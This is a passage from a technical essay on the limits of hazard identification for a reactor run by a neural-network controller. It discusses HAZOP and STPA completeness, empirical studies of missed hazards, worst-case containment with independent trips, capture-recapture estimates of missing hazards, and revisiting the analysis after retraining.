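A setpoint is a number that the network sends at a certain time. The network can fail to send one when it is due, send one when none is due, send it at the wrong time, or send the wrong value. A list with the categories provision, timing and value covers all of these errors, so it is complete by definition. SHARD's five guide words and STPA's four types are complete in the same way. Pumfrey describes an older classification with a class called "Byzantine", which includes every way a component can fail. A list with "Byzantine" as its only row would be complete, but it wouldn't help the reactor team. "Value" is only slightly better, because it covers every wrong number.

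A list that is complete in contexts would include every plant state in which an error matters. Load and temperature vary continuously, so the team has to group states into bands. For example, five bands of load between 50 and 100% and four bands of coolant temperature between 10 and 30 °C would give 20 cells that cover the whole range. But the same feed can be safe in one part of a cell and unsafe in another. In the cell with 90 to 100% load and coolant at 20 to 25 °C, a feed of 92% is acceptable at 21 °C, where the jacket can support 94%, but too high at 24 °C, where it can support only 89%.

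The team could judge each cell by its worst corner. That works for the jacket, because its limit falls steadily as the coolant warms, but the network's response may not change as steadily. The grid also leaves out fouling on the jacket. Adding three levels of fouling would make 60 cells, and adding three levels each of feedstock quality, sensor error and valve condition would bring the total to 1,620. The list would be finite, but like the guarantee in DEPLOY-RL, it would cover only the variables that somebody thought to include.

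Scenarios are even harder to list completely because they unfold over time. If the network can raise, lower or hold the feed each minute, there are $3^{60}$, or about $4\times10^{28}$, possible sequences of feed actions in an hour, without counting changes to the coolant. The team can group these into a few patterns, such as jumps, ramps and swings, but some harmful scenarios depend on facts unrelated to the controller.

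The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how a team can miss such a route. Operators were restarting the plant by warming its reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that everyone believed this reaction was impossible. Tests had once shown the catalyst to be unreactive, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. A team that believed this could have listed "more temperature" as a deviation and still left out the runaway reaction.

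Completeness can still be a useful goal. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call it impossible, since any decent method comes with at least an informal test of relative completeness. In the same exchange, Ladkin quotes Drew Rae's condition that the question has a definite answer only if the team can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. The weights are such a model for the network alone, but nobody has one for a corroding valve or for the plant around the network.

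Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. The reactor team can do this by checking its list of signals against the control system's configuration, confirming that it considered every guide word for every attribute and regime, and stating at the top what it left out. Pumfrey made a similar distinction in analysing computer hardware. Analysts could check their list of components against the computer's memory map, but could not guarantee that they had imagined every way each component might fail.

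### What do ordinary HAZOPs miss?

Researchers have measured how much conventional studies miss, but none of the studies below covers a learned process controller.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises experiments by Suokas that checked HAZOP against accident reports and other analyses. HAZOP found 71% of the hazards in the accident reports. It found 89% of the hazards that were identified across the whole experiment and that HAZOP is designed to find. A single team found every hazard in only one of three studies, and its share fell as low as 50% when the count included deviations and contributing conditions. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

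Leveson describes a more detailed comparison with a later incident, from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system. The system had both automated and human controls. Before the plant started up, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. The team did not identify that a seal gas supply valve needed to close when another unit, the methanator, tripped, and this contributed to a later hydrogen fire. Qualified STPA analysts then studied the same system using only the early design information, without knowing about the fire. Both analyses identified ordinary physical problems, such as blocked valves.

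Leveson, who created STPA, considers this the most scientific comparison of the two methods so far and reports that the HAZOP had important omissions. But HAZOP had already missed something at this plant, so it could not have done well on that incident. To find out how often each method misses a hazard, researchers would need to choose plants without regard to their incidents. Leveson also points out that many published comparisons were biased in the other direction because they matched expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA.

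Teams find some hazards only when they know what event they have to explain. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes a water tank on an offshore platform that collapsed because water had sealed its vent line. Investigators found the cause by doing a HAZOP on the drawings after the collapse. Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP beforehand would probably have missed it. The guide words were adequate, but before the collapse, a team would have had little reason to imagine that sequence of events.

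Crawley also gives an example in HAZOP's favour. A 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde platform found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal on a mud-gas separator, and the platform's designers made the seal deeper. The same kind of seal blew out on Deepwater Horizon and released gas into the drilling area.

Two teams can also disagree about the same system. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply vehicle-mounted defence equipment. The contractors used HAZOP, checklists and past experience, and spent 344 and 350 hours on hazard listing and related tasks. Halfway through, they had 45 and 33 hazards, with only 22 in common. Only one team had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. By the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. They still disagreed about the severity of 12 of those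 35, although some of the disagreement came from differences between their designs.

The number of rows in a study is a poor measure of its coverage. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) reports on three robot projects of similar complexity, each with a different analyst. The analysts applied guide words to diagrams of how people would use the robots. The paper's table counts deviations in the messages between people and robots, but the hazards come from the whole of each study.

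| Project | Deviations considered | Share the analyst interpreted | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,397 | 42% | 21 |
| MIRAS | 676 | 24% | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,196 | 4% | 28 |

The analyst who interpreted the smallest share of deviations listed the most hazards. The robots differed, so this doesn't show that one analyst was better than another. In the MIRAS project, the method found every hazard from an earlier workshop and several new ones, but Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard.

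Published critiques mostly agree. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call scenario identification an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment. Paul Baybutt's criticisms of HAZOP, as summarised by Primatech, include its difficulty with multiple deviations and its lack of guidance on finding causes. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives people a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive.

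The Process Improvement Institute, which has led many thousands of HAZOPs, is more confident. It says a study will find nearly all major accident scenarios if the leader and team are expert, the drawings are up to date, and the team also studies start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. The institute says that when a HAZOP misses something, it is usually because the client refused the start-up study. This is plausible because many accidents happen during start-up. But the first claim is hard to test, because one can always blame a missed scenario on a condition that the study did not meet.

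### Is a disciplined list good enough?

One response is to accept an incomplete list. Nobody expects a complete list for a pump, and plants operate with incomplete ones because one safeguard often covers many deviations. The robot studies considered thousands of deviations but ended with fewer than 30 hazards each. For the reactor, all eight unsafe control actions derived earlier led to high temperature. The trip at 95 °C acts against all eight and would also act against an unlisted action that led to high temperature. Pumfrey defends the computer hardware analysis similarly, arguing that the uncertainty is "no worse" than in any other analysis and that reviewers can agree that the list is acceptably complete.

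Comparing the network with a pump overstates how well the network's failures are known. Pumps stop, leak or run slowly, and engineers have decades of records of how often they do. Engineers have no comparable record for learned process controllers, so a list of the same length probably covers less of what can go wrong. A shared safeguard also works only for the hazard it was designed for. If unreacted feed builds up in a reactor at 80 °C, a high-temperature trip will not respond until the feed begins to react.

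A more pessimistic view is that listing deviations cannot work for a learned policy, because its errors need not follow any physical failure mode. Pumfrey notes that few physical laws limit what software can do. Leveson adds that software doesn't wear out, and that it usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. This is harder to analyse in a trained network because its developers never chose its individual responses.

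Pumfrey distinguishes the deviations that are possible, which only a "perfect observer" would know, from those that the guide words suggest and those for which the team finds a credible cause. SHARD lets the team shorten its list by dropping a suggested deviation if it can't find a plausible cause. That is reasonable for a valve, but with a neural network the cause may be a bad response in the weights, which nobody would see by reading them. The reactor team should therefore keep a row such as "feed rises as the coolant warms" until an engineer has run the network in those conditions.

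The causes of a bad output may be impossible to list in full, but many of a network's errors have recognisable origins, such as a regime missing from its training data or a misleading correlation in the records. An engineer can also run a copy of a fixed network in a million states, which nobody can do with a valve. The physical effects of a bad output are much more limited than its causes, because the network can affect the reactor only through two flows, and the reactor takes minutes to respond.

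### Assuming any output at all

Because the physical effects are limited, a team could instead assume that the network might send any output the actuators allow, and show that other protection can contain the result. Pumfrey describes this approach for components whose failure behaviour nobody knows in detail. It lets a team complete the system-level analysis without examining the component. Later changes to the component do not affect the argument, so retraining a learned controller would leave this part of the review intact.

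To try this on the reactor, suppose it is running at full load and 85 °C, with coolant at 10 °C. By the earlier figures, 1% more feed eventually adds 0.6 °C and the reactor completes 63% of a change in ten minutes, so each 1% of heat that the jacket fails to remove warms the reactor by about 0.06 °C a minute at first. With no cooling, that rate becomes 6 °C a minute. Suppose also the vessel normally holds two minutes' worth of unreacted feed, which could add up to 12 °C, and can withstand 140 °C.

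| Feed | Coolant | What happens | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | Reaches 95 °C in under two minutes | Trip stops the feed and opens the coolant |
| None | None | Leftover feed warms the reactor to 97 °C at most | Trip opens the coolant |
| 100% | Full | Cools to 78 °C or lower, and unreacted feed may build up | None yet |
| None | Full | Cools, and production stops | None needed for safety |

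The trip protects against full feed with no coolant, since the leftover feed could heat the reactor from 95 °C to at most 107 °C. The operator can't be counted as protection, because less than a minute passes between the 90 °C alarm and the trip. The trip must also have its own temperature sensor and valves.

The worst case for this reactor is a sequence of outputs in which the network sends full feed and full coolant until the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up, then shuts off the coolant. The trip at 95 °C would come too late to remove that feed. Each minute's worth of unreacted feed would heat the reactor by 6 °C, so 7.5 minutes' worth would be enough to take it from 95 °C to 140 °C. The team therefore needs another independent device, such as one that stops the feed when the reactor falls below 80 °C, and an engineer has to check that too little unreacted feed builds up above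 80 °C to matter. A list of the network's likely errors might not have included this sequence.

The team can also make the worst case milder. A mechanical stop that kept the coolant valve at least half open would let the jacket keep removing 55% of the full-load heat. The reactor would then take nearly four minutes to reach the trip instead of less than two. The stop would not restrict normal operation, because the network runs only above 60% load, where the reactor needs more coolant than a half-open valve supplies.

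Even if every output is contained, the deviation list is still needed to keep demands on the trip rare. Suppose the trip fails on one demand in 100. If the network drives the reactor to 95 °C once a month, the trip will fail to stop it about once in eight years, compared with about once in 1,000 years if the network does so once in ten years. The list is also needed to limit lost production, because a network that trips the plant every week may be safe but is not worth using.

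Pumfrey finds a similar drawback in fault trees, where analysts often assume that any computer hardware failure can cause any wrong output. The assumption is safe at system level, but it gives software designers no guidance on what to guard against. If the review stopped here, the developers of the reactor's network would have no such guidance either.

Pumfrey considers the approach viable only for fairly small and very independent components, because containing the worst behaviour of large or tightly coupled ones is either infeasible or too expensive. The twelve manipulated variables of the Tennessee Eastman plant would have 4,096 combinations of extreme values, not counting sequences. The plant also recycles material, so a trip that protects one section may upset another. A company with such a plant could divide the work among several controllers or put independent limits on each variable,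 but either would lose some of the benefit of coordinating all the variables with one network.

### When can a team stop?

The team still has to decide when its list is long enough. Pumfrey says this "stopping problem" should not arise if the purpose of the analysis is clear, because the team is finished when it has answered the question it set out to answer. Rejecting a design may take very little work. If the reactor had no independent trip, the team could stop at the first row of the any-output table and send the design back. Accepting a design takes longer, and the team needs some evidence that further sessions would find little.

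**New entries per session** are the easiest measure. Suppose five sessions on the reactor produce 30, 18, 11, 7 and 4 new deviations. Each total is about 60% of the one before. If that continued indefinitely, the team would find another

$$4 \times \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 6$$

deviations, in addition to the 70 it already has.

The count may be falling because of the team rather than the plant. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can hit a team in less than five minutes, and recommends stopping at once, even partway through a node. Pasman and Rogers report that teams are much less productive in the afternoon after a morning session, and that the recommended limit is half a day. A team can also run out of new deviations because it looks at the controller in only one way, as the reactor team would have if it had considered only the value and timing of each setpoint. Before it stops looking for deviations,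 the team should therefore hold at least one session with a different set of prompts, such as the regime table, and preferably with someone new.

**Overlap between two teams** gives an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. For hazard lists, the formula in Caseley and colleagues is

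$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers found by each team and $N_{12}$ is the number found by both.

Suppose team A lists 24 deviations for the reactor and team B lists 20, with 12 in common. Team A found 12 of team B's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all deviations, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the teams have listed 32, so about eight are missing. Even under ideal conditions, the estimated total has a standard error of about five.

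For the defence equipment, the same formula gave these results.

| Stage | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the estimated number of missing hazards was about one. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show that hazard identification had matured. But the combined list also shrank by ten hazards, and a different auditor matched the entries the second time. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from merged or deleted entries and different judgements about what counts as a match.

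The estimate relies on several assumptions, and the reactor teams could easily break them.

- **The teams work independently.** If both use the same supplier's documents and the same guide words, they will tend to miss the same things, and the estimate will be too low. If one team consists of process engineers and the other of machine-learning specialists, they may overlap very little, which makes the estimate too high.
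- **Every deviation is equally easy to find.** Suppose there are really 60 deviations, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 15% of the obscure ones. On average each team lists 24, with about 17 in common. The formula gives a total of 34, which suggests that about three are missing when the true number is 29.
- **Both teams study the same thing.** They need the same version of the network, the same operating regimes and the same definition of a deviation.
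- **Someone can match the entries.** One defence contractor listed "human error" where the other had three separate hazards, including inadequate training. If the reactor's matcher counted 15 common entries instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 40 to 32. With 10, it would rise to 48.

The difference between obvious and obscure deviations probably matters most for a learned controller. Two teams will both list low coolant flow, but both may miss a reversed response that the network learned from a shared coolant supply. Low overlap between their lists is therefore a good reason to continue, but high overlap is weaker evidence that they can stop. A second team is expensive, and the defence project had two only because two companies were bidding. A plant could reduce the cost by giving the second team three regimes instead of the whole controller, though the result would apply only to those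 three.

Later revision adds some of what the teams missed. Pasman and Rogers consider it crucial to learn from near misses and upsets after a HAZOP, as well as from accidents, and they note a tendency to require that the HAZOP be repeated every five years. They also question whether operators add scenarios from their own experience. At Moerdijk, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, but the plant did not change its assumptions in response.

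Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, that could have meant checking for changes in the catalyst. Each row of the reactor's list could include the assumption it depends on, so that it is clear which rows to revisit when the plant changes.

| Event | Rows to reopen |
|---|---|
| The network is retrained | Those that engineers settled by running the old version |
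| Coolant exceeds 25 °C for the first time | Those for warm coolant, using what the network actually did |
| The feedstock or catalyst changes | Those whose consequences depend on the reaction |
| An upset occurs that is not on the list | Those for similar regimes, using the same guide word |

Retraining is the most demanding of these events because it can happen often. If the team dropped a deviation because the old network never raised the feed while cutting the coolant in a test, the team has to repeat that test on the new network. The containment rows stay valid as long as nobody has changed the trip, the valves or the reaction.

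The plant can also use each upset to measure its list the way Suokas measured HAZOP. If the network contributes to ten upsets in its first year and seven were on the list, the list covered 70% of them, close to HAZOP's 71%. But ten upsets are too few for a precise figure, and the true share could be from about 35% to 93%.
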